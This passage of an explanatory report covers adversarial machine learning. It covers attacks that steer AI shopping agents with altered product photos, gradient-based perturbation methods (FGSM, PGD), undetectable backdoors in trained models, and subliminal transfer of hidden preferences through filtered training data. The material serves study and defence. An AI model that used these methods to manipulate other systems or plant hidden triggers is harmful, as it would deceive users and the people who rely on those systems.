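# Manipulating AI systems in ways people cannot detect, and the risk of relying on AI labour

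## How a model reads its input, and what counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err where a person would judge correctly. In the best-known one, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a neural network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint for people to notice. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such inputs, along with other attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against them.

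For years the field dealt mostly with spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. It has widened because companies and their customers now give AI systems work that requires judgement, such as checking whether a news photograph is genuine, moderating posts or choosing what to buy. In this report, "AI labour" means work of this kind. If an input can look normal to everyone who checks it and still change what the system concludes, giving the work to AI may introduce a weakness that the people who did it before did not have. How serious the weakness is depends on technical details, starting with what a model does to an input.

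### From pixels and words to an answer

A model is a mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input must also be numbers. A digital photograph already consists of them. Each pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Text must first be converted by software that cuts it into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. The model combines the input numbers with its weights to produce scores, and its answer follows from those scores.

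A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The spam filters that Lowd and Meek studied in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* are very simple classifiers. Each word has a weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. In an invented example, "pills" weighs 2.0, "offer" weighs 0.5 and the threshold is 1. A message with both words scores 2.5, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "agenda" at −0.9 and "minutes" at −0.8, the score drops to 0.8 and the message goes through, still offering pills to anyone who opens it.

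Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the loss, a single number that is large when the model's answers on known examples are bad and small when they are good. With one common loss, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.36, and one that gives it only 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. As a result of this process, no programmer wrote the rules by which the finished model works, and a short code patch cannot make it free of errors, as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) stresses.

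Training uses a gradient to determine which way to adjust each weight. A gradient lists how much the result would rise or fall if each adjustable number went up slightly. For the toy spam filter, the gradient of the score with respect to the message is the list of word weights, so one more "agenda" always lowers the score by 0.9. A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them, so its gradient differs from one input to the next, but software can compute it quickly. Training takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can leave the weights alone, take the gradient with respect to the *input*, and learn which pixels to brighten or darken so that the loss rises.

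Many systems also rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent an input, so that inputs with similar content get similar lists. The embeddings of photographs of two different wristwatches should be close together, and that of a teapot photograph further away. CLIP, a family of publicly available models, puts pictures and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a watch is also close to the phrase "a wristwatch". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

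A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. A shopper can give it photographs of two watches and ask which is the better buy. Its image encoder turns each photograph into embeddings, and the rest of the model works from those embeddings. An agent is a system that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, such as searching a shop and placing an order. In the experiments of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), for example, agents built on commercial models had to buy one of eight products shown in shuffled positions in a mock shop.

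### Four questions about an attacker

We can judge whether a system is secure only after specifying who might attack it. A threat model describes that attacker. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, does so by goal, knowledge and capability, meaning what the attacker can alter. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) adds the observer, the person or other system to whom the manipulated input must look acceptable. Older work mostly left the observer implicit. Together these give four questions, applied below to a seller whose product photograph is shown to an AI shopping assistant.

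| Question | The seller's case |
|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | The assistant recommends or buys the seller's product although a better one is on offer |
| What does the attacker know? | Nothing about the assistant's internals, but everything about some publicly released image encoders |
| What can the attacker change? | The pixels of the seller's own photograph, within a limit; not the shop's pages, rival listings or the shopper's request |
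| Who must not notice? | The shopper, and anyone who later inspects the photograph for tampering |

Zhang and colleagues showed ChatGPT and five other vision-language models a $50 watch next to a $440 Casio G-Shock, and every model recommended the Casio. They then altered the photograph of the cheap watch slightly to move its embedding towards that of a $10,000 Rolex, and every model switched to the cheap watch. They also tested ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, on a screenshot of Amazon search results after replacing one product's picture with an altered photograph of a candy watch. Atlas recommended the candy. This second test was closer to real shopping, though it used a prepared screenshot rather than a live listing.

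Small differences in the answers to the four questions change what a result means. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) also studies a merchant who controls only their own product image, but its attacker must also know where things will appear on the agent's screen, from a copy of the screenshot or a stable page layout. The paper acknowledges that an ordinary merchant would not have this knowledge and that its setting is a controlled benchmark. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025), the attacker sees only the agent's final responses. A shop would learn less about its actual sellers from a high success rate under the first paper's assumptions than from a moderate one under the second's.

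What counts as an attack also depends partly on the observer. Zhang and colleagues count something as an attack only if the model's response serves the attacker's purpose and the observer finds nothing unusual in what they see. A photograph covered in obvious static doesn't qualify even if it leads to a sale, and neither does a well-disguised photograph that changes no recommendation.

It is harder to say whether sellers are attacking a model when they only write text to appeal to it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features, and treats this as the way sellers will adapt to a new kind of customer. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization* has its adversary reword descriptions in much the same way, also without false information, but treats this as an attack surface. Both views of the text seem fair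 to me, since good copy has always been written for whoever is choosing. The altered pixels are more clearly an attack. They give a human shopper no information about the watch, and they work only because the shopper and the model, in effect, receive different pictures.

The seller attacks through an input to an assistant that is already trained and in service. This differs from poisoning, in which attackers tamper with the data from which a model learns. The altered photograph also carries no hidden instruction, so this is not a prompt injection, in which text in the material that a model processes ends up working as a command.

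### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access to a model can inspect its internals, including its weights, and so can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. Those outputs may include the model's scores or just its final answer, and the final answer alone gives the attacker less information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to the subject, acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Researchers study them anyway to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

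Lowd and Meek's spam experiments give an idea of how much access to a filter helps an attacker. They trained two kinds of filter on messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then tried to get spam past them. A spammer with no feedback could pick words that were frequent in public collections of ordinary English and rare in a public archive of spam. With the right collection for each filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. With words from Reuters news, it took 112 additions against one filter and 735 against the other, and the spammer would not have known which filter needed more. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam because so much spam already contained them. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 words.

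Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows what the system is for, can guess what sort of data its makers trained it on, and, if it takes images, knows that the inputs are pixels. That is often enough to build or borrow a substitute. The seller in the table has only black-box access to the shopping assistant, so the seller uses a public encoder as a substitute. The seller has white-box access to this encoder, and it may process pictures in a similar way. If an attack built on the substitute also works on the real target, researchers say that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can also test several altered pictures through a private account and publish only the one that works.

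### Measuring the change

Answering the third question, what the attacker can change, requires a numerical limit. The change is called the perturbation, and the largest change that a threat model allows is the perturbation budget, written ε. Most work on images measures the size of a perturbation in one of two ways.

If an attacker alters a three-pixel grey image from 120, 64 and 200 to 123, 60 and 200, the pixel values change by +3, −4 and 0.

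- The ℓ∞ measure ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any one value, ignoring its sign: max(3, 4, 0) = 4.
- The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance between the two images, found as in Pythagoras' theorem: √(3² + 4² + 0²) = √25 = 5.

Researchers often rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so 4 becomes 4/255 and 5 becomes 5/255. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ for most of their attacks. This budget lets an attacker change every colour value in the picture at once, each by up to 8 steps out of 255.

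The two measures can disagree about which change is larger. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 photograph by one step gives an ℓ∞ of 1 and an ℓ2 of about 388. Changing only one value, from 0 to 255, gives a smaller ℓ2 of 255 but the largest possible ℓ∞, also 255. So a budget means little unless its measure is named. Neither measure was designed as a model of human eyesight. Hendrycks and colleagues regard small changes of this sort as a useful simplification that researchers should not rely on too heavily, because someone trying to get a picture past a copyright detector can rotate it, and malware does not have to resemble any harmless program.

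There are also two ways to use a measure of change. One is to look for the smallest change that produces a given wrong answer. The other is to set a limit on the size of the change and look for the one within it that fools the model most thoroughly. Biggio and Roli think the first has misled people into believing that adversarial examples should be as faint as possible. Finding the smallest change is useful to a scientist who wants to know how sensitive a model is, but a seller only needs a change that works reliably and that the shopper won't notice.

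### From spam to neural networks

Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research, complain that much of the literature dates the field from 2014, when adversarial examples for neural networks became widely known. The field is at least ten years older. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, in which each feature of a message that the adversary alters reduces his net gain. He stops when further changes would lose him more than he would gain by getting through. They note that a spammer will not garble his emails so badly that they no longer sell anything, so their account already includes an observer, the customer. Their list of similar contests includes merchants who kept changing their websites to frustrate the "shopbots"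 of the day.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and dropped it. They measured an attack by adding up a penalty for each changed feature, an early measure similar to the distances above. From 2005, spammers put their messages inside attached images, where text filters could not read them. When filters began to extract text from images, spammers added noise to the images. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), introduced network attacks that pass for normal traffic and so evade detectors that look for anything unusual.

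These early targets were mostly linear, like the toy spam filter, and some researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack evaded its nonlinear version with only 0.025% of malicious files. They credited the nonlinearity, which they thought an attacker would find hard to invert, but their attack was suited to linear models. A group including Biggio, Šrndić and Laskov then followed the gradient of the nonlinear model, and evaded both it and neural networks. Within a year, Šrndić and Laskov had used this method to show that the supposedly robust kind of PDF detector was vulnerable too.

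The finding that made the subject famous also came in 2013, from researchers who were not thinking about attackers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would change its label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but the altered images looked like the originals. They could make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a whole row of assorted photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. They named these inputs adversarial examples.

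Adversarial changes reduce a network's accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some that shared no training images with the first.

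## What it means for a manipulation to be undetectable to people

There are at least four ways people can fail to detect a manipulation. One is that the altered input looks just like the original, as it did with the photographs that Szegedy and colleagues altered. It helps to distinguish these ways because a check that works against one can be useless against another.

### Four kinds of undetectability

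The change may be too small to perceive, as with the panda that a network labels a gibbon. A researcher can test for this by showing people the original and altered pictures side by side, in random order, and asking which was altered. If they are right only about half the time, they are guessing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer the word "indistinguishable" for such changes, because it makes clear that people are comparing a picture with its original. Few real observers can make that comparison. For example, a shopper looking at a photograph of a watch has no unaltered copy of it.

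The manipulation may instead be in a channel that the person never sees. Some court filings, for example, have contained white letters on a white page. Software that extracts the document's text will pick up the letters, while a lawyer reading the page sees only blank space there. Testing for this kind of manipulation means comparing everything the software receives with everything on the person's screen or printout and looking closely at whatever only the software gets, since neither good eyesight nor an experiment on perception would reveal it.

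A manipulation can also go undetected when people see or hear the content but find it ordinary. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a voicemail or television advertisement that sounds innocent to the people in the room but makes their voice assistant unlock the house or buy something. To test whether people can detect such manipulations, researchers can mix altered items with genuine ones, show people one item at a time without the originals for comparison, and ask which they think someone has tampered with. People will suspect some of the genuine items too, so the test should measure how much more often they suspect the altered ones.

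Finally, even a crude manipulation may go unnoticed because nobody is looking. A shopping agent can go through fifty product pages and give its user one recommendation, and a company can train a model on more documents than its staff could read in a lifetime. Adding some harmless but plainly odd items to the material and counting how many are reported would show whether anyone is checking.

Which of these an attacker needs depends on the observer. Zhang and colleagues have in mind an observer who accepts an ordinary-looking picture, even if it differs visibly from the original. Some attackers need even less. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and have to get it past software that recognises copyrighted video. The streamers can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because their viewers want to see the fight for free and won't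 complain.

### Why researchers measure pixels, and where that fails

Researchers who attack image models rarely run any of these tests. They set a limit, ε, on the size of the perturbation and assume that changes within it don't alter the picture's content.

There are good practical reasons to use a budget. Attack software may try hundreds of versions of a picture, and nobody can ask a panel of people about each one. A computer can check a budget instantly, and two research groups with the same budget can compare results. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, add that defining visual similarity precisely would require a formal account of human perception, which is extremely hard to give. They accept that two pictures within a small budget of each other look alike. But two pictures can also look alike when they are far apart by the same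 measure.

If you shift a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every value in it changes by 255, the largest change possible. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each of their test photographs, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's size. A classifier that was right on 76% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, was right on only 31% when they chose the worst combination for each photograph. Most people would notice a tilt of 30 degrees, so many of these changes would fail a side-by-side comparison. But a tilted photograph looks carelessly taken rather than manipulated, and people can still recognise what it shows.

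A change can also stay within the budget and still alter what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A model that still answers "3" is wrong, although keeping its answer after a small change is exactly what designers of robust models want it to do.

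They made more such digits within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and showed them to people. An alteration succeeded if more than 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. Software succeeded on 37% of the digits, and researchers working by hand succeeded on 88%. They then tested the digits on a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of ordinary test digits, it would give the right label and no change within the budget could alter its answer. On the handmade digits, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

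The guarantee held, but it guaranteed the wrong thing. Still, a budget of 0.4 is 102 steps out of 255, almost thirteen times what Zhang and colleagues used on photographs, and a stroke or two can change a digit. Turning a watch into a teapot within a budget of 8 steps would be very hard. This failure matters more to people who build defences for large budgets than to the shopper.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a perfect replacement for ε is out of reach for now, because finding one is as hard as solving image recognition perfectly. Suppose a distance measure always placed two pictures of the same kind of thing closer together than two pictures of different kinds. A program could then store one labelled picture of each kind and give any new picture the label of the nearest one, without ever making a mistake.

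### Whether people share the weakness

Several groups have tested whether the faint changes that fool neural networks also fool people. If they did, giving people's work to AI would only preserve an existing weakness.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool ten neural networks at once, and gave each network a first layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and pressed a button to say whether it was, for example, a cat or a dog. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is enough to notice. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but removed nearly all its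 effect on networks.

Most participants made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another part of the experiment, neither option was correct. For example, when an aeroplane was perturbed towards "dog", people chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance would predict. The perturbations must therefore have done more than degrade the image. Given unlimited time, though, people generally recognised the true object, even with a perturbation of 32 steps. This is some reassurance that people would also recognise objects at the ε Zhang and colleagues used, which was a quarter as large.

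In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used budgets of 2 to 16 steps, with about 390 people in each of three experiments. In the most convincing experiment, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People who were just picking the more distorted picture would have chosen the same picture for both questions.

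At a budget of 2 steps, participants chose the version that matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had played no part in making the pictures did so on 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the budget, and the study had enough participants that even the two-point difference from chance is statistically reliable. But participants were answering a very odd question. When people were simply asked to classify one altered picture at a time, they made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 steps.

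Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use such perturbations to make a politician's photograph look slightly more trustworthy to a very large audience. They did not test this, and I would not assume it from experiments with images of cats and trucks. Their experiments show that people respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks. I think the difference in degree matters far more for AI labour than this similarity, because a perturbation that barely affects a person's forced choice can completely change a network's answer.

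Research on stranger-looking images has had mixed results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably anticipate the labels that machines gave to images made to fool the machines, including some that resemble television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and machines, and it fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for factors such as which images and labels people had to choose from. Many of these images are conspicuously weird, so the dispute is less relevant to changes that people overlook.

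An attacker cannot hide a change to text the way they can hide a faint change in an image's colour, because readers can see every altered word. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a survey of 378 people about text altered by nine published attacks, which swap words to fool a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative.

| | Altered reviews | Original reviews |
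|---|---|---|
| People read the intended opinion in | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| People suspected a computer had altered | 60.33% | 21.43% |

People picked out 45% of the swapped words in the altered reviews they suspected. In another set of reviews, where the researchers told them how many words to look for, they found 52%. The first row of the table counts against the attacks as much as the second. If a swapped word turns praise into criticism for human readers too, the classifier may be right to change its answer.

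I would not read the 60% as the rate at which people detect manipulated text at work. The participants knew that some of the reviews were computer-altered, and no review was longer than 50 words. An attacker can also discard the clumsy versions and use one of the roughly 40% that readers took for human writing. Dyrmishi points out in a later summary, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, that the study predates the surge in large language models, whose fluent text may arouse much less suspicion.

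### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier then misread the sign in the way they intended in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

Anyone can see the stickers. A white sticker on red paint also changes some colour values by far more than 8 steps, so the attack would exceed any ℓ∞ budget normally used for photographs. The manipulation might still go undetected if passers-by take the stickers for graffiti, which researchers could test by asking them. In a self-driving car, it may also go undetected because the passengers aren't watching the road.

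The attack was also less general than its fame suggests. A classifier only has to name the sign it is shown, while a detector has to find the sign in a wider scene, as a car must. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a prompt reply to the attack, reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors, and sensibly limited that claim to the time of writing.

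*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the stop sign. Someone who inspected the sign would find nothing wrong with it, because the manipulation exists only in the image the car receives. The attack is hidden in a channel that people outside the car never see, rather than in content that looks ordinary, but the attacker needs access to the camera.

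### Backdoors that software cannot find either

An attacker who trains a model, or supplies its training data, can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. Snoogle then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a trivial detail, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the bank's model approves the loan.

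Goldwasser and colleagues define "undetectable" to cover detection by computers as well as people. Honest training produces a model *h*, while a dishonest trainer produces another model, *h̃*, and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input *x* into a nearby input *x′* on which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell *h̃* from *h* appreciably better than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes programs whose running time grows very quickly with the size of the problem, such as those that try every possible key. The backdoor is black-box or white-box undetectable, depending on which kind of access the program has.

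Digital signatures can make a backdoor black-box undetectable. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoored model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, and if so it changes its answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who inspected the model's internals might still find the part that checks signatures.

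White-box undetectability is harder to achieve. Some training methods start by drawing random numbers, and a dishonest trainer can substitute numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. The trainer then follows the rest of the method correctly, using the proper data. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient program can find the pattern, even given the weights and the training data. The proofs cover two fairly simple kinds of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the technique works with other popular training methods.

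If a training method produced perfectly robust models and someone found an undetectable backdoor for it, a dishonest trainer could deliver a model that passes every efficient test of robustness even though every input to it has an adversarial example. The buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. They can supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the trainer used them. They can also add noise to every input, but they must know roughly how large the attacker's changes will be, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

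None of this requires poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning could hide a backdoor so well, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a result that supports their doubt. If an attacker plants a secret rule only through the labels on training examples, and the model learns the rule from them, then a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with this. When the secret rule was easy, the attack worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When it was cryptographically hard, neither the attack nor the defender did better than chance.

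However, Kaneko's defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a bank that suspects nothing does not have. The proof is about identifying the trigger, and Kaneko says that noticing a backdoor is a separate problem.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which training data that look meaningless pass on a trait from one model to another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format. They then train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it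 often answers "owl".

Cloud and colleagues' proposed explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. In their account, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its weights closer to the teacher's in general, so the student also acquires the teacher's preference for owls.

Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by adjusting a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the standing instructions that precede each conversation. They trained one student with instructions that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under those same instructions and in 0.9% under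 instructions that called it Qwen.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-tuned settings. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Full training did pass on the preference with far more data, so "artifact" is too strong a word. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found the effect with full training in the small model Pythia-160M.

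They found it even between models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker. They looked at students that named the animal more readily than any student in a comparison group taught by an unbiased teacher. Among these students, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when student and teacher were the same Pythia model, and 0.8 points when the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their original training data.

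The number lists fit awkwardly among the four kinds of undetectability. They look ordinary, and hardly anyone would bother to read them, but even a reader who knew all about the owl would see only numbers, whereas everybody can see the stickers on the stop sign once they are pointed out. Software may do better than people. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often each number came up. These lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, and 5 to 36% in another family of models. Part of the signal is therefore a surplus of certain numbers, which a program could look for if it had lists from an unbiased copy of the model to compare.

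An attacker would probably prefer to use ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and had it answer everyday requests. They then removed every answer that referred to the subject of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers picked up the preference anyway, including students from other model families. The data got past 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found that the answers do contain subtle traces of the preference, and that people and language models can often identify it by reading them. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a search for such traces that used only the text, not a model's internals. Unlike the owl numbers,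 then, this data contains at least some signs that people can read, and a patient reader who went through enough of it would have a chance of noticing them.

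## How small image changes that fool a model are found, and why they exist

A computer with a network's weights can use the gradient to work out almost instantly which of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph of a panda to raise and which to lower so that the network labels it a gibbon. No person could work this out by looking at the photograph. Researchers understand this search well, but they still disagree about why such tiny changes work, and the answer affects what a fix would require.

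### The attacker's problem

An attacker with white-box access faces an optimisation problem, meaning a search for the input that makes some number as large or as small as possible. Let x be the original image, written as a list of numbers, y its correct label, δ (delta) the perturbation and L the loss. An attacker who will settle for any wrong answer wants to

maximise L(x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction.

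An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, such as "gibbon", instead minimises L(x + δ, t), the loss the model would have if "gibbon" were correct. In both cases, the software limits every pixel value to between 0 and 255 so that the result is still a picture. The same search works on other numbers that depend smoothly on the pixels. Zhang and colleagues used closeness to the Rolex's embedding instead of a label when they altered the photograph of the cheap watch.

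Szegedy and colleagues wanted to find the smallest change that would make a model give a chosen wrong label. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until they had the smallest change that worked. This required running a slow optimisation routine repeatedly for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues found a faster method that needs only one gradient.

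### One step: the gradient-sign method

Close to a given image, the loss behaves almost like a weighted sum of the changes to the pixels. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the entries of the gradient, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δ separately, anywhere from −ε to +ε. The sum is therefore largest when every value moves the full distance, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

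x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method. Suppose a grey image has three pixels with values 120, 64 and 200, and raising each by 1 changes the loss by 0.03, −0.05 and 0.01 respectively. If each pixel can change by at most ε = 4, the attacker changes them to 124, 60 and 204, and the loss should rise by about 4 × (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.36. The third pixel moves as far as the second, although it affects the loss only a fifth as much, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes, so the best changes would be proportional to the gradient. To get a chosen wrong label, the attacker takes the gradient of the loss for that label and subtracts ε times its sign from the image.

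Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image with a single step of this kind against GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. They set ε to the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. They also tried the method on handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. These digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after such a change. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, and its average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%.

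### Why direction matters more than size

A linear score shows how such small changes can have a large effect. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, rescaled here to run from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes every value by 2/255, or about 0.0078.

If each value moves in the direction of its weight's sign, every move raises the score by 0.01 × 0.0078, or about 0.000078. The total is

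150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

If the directions are random, about half the moves raise the score and half lower it, and they mostly cancel. What typically remains grows with the square root of the number of moves, which is about 388:

388 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03.

The two perturbations are the same size under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and differ only in which values they raise and which they lower, yet one moves the score 388 times as far as the other. Random noise would typically have to move each value by about 776 steps to match the larger effect, but a pixel value has a range of only 255 steps.

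Many classifiers treat a score like this as the logarithm of the odds. Adding 11.8 to the score then multiplies the odds by more than 130,000, which turns a label at 10,000 to 1 against into a 13 to 1 favourite. Adding 0.03 multiplies the odds by only 1.03. This is why a photograph can keep its label despite a good deal of camera noise, yet be given a different one after a much fainter, calculated change.

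In general the aligned shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A large n therefore does not make a model fragile if the weights are small enough to offset it. Results from Szegedy and colleagues fit this formula. They trained linear digit classifiers with different penalties on large weights. Fooling the classifier with the heaviest penalty took an average change of 0.14, more than twice the 0.062 needed with the lightest. But the heavier penalty also raised the error on ordinary digits from 7.4% to 20%.

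### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The one-step method relies on the gradient at the original image. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes short steps and recalculates:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value a short distance α in the direction of its sign.
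3. Return any value that has gone past the budget to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising.

As a formula, with Π for the return to the allowed region,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gradient at xₜ)).

With a budget of 4 and steps of 3, a pixel that starts at 120 goes to 123 and then to 126, which the projection cuts back to 124. If the other pixels have by then changed so much that the gradient for this one has switched sign, it goes down to 121. (The method climbs the loss, despite its name. Mathematically this is descent on the negative of the loss.)

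*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a search like this gets stuck at poor solutions by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together, with no outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the region. An attacker can therefore choose from many different perturbations that work about equally well. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and they used the method to train more resistant models.

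A search for a perturbation that fools a model may miss a better one in some isolated spot. A successful search proves that the model can be fooled, but after a failed search, another attack may still succeed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that robust accuracy measured with real attacks is therefore only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

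### Nearly linear models in many dimensions

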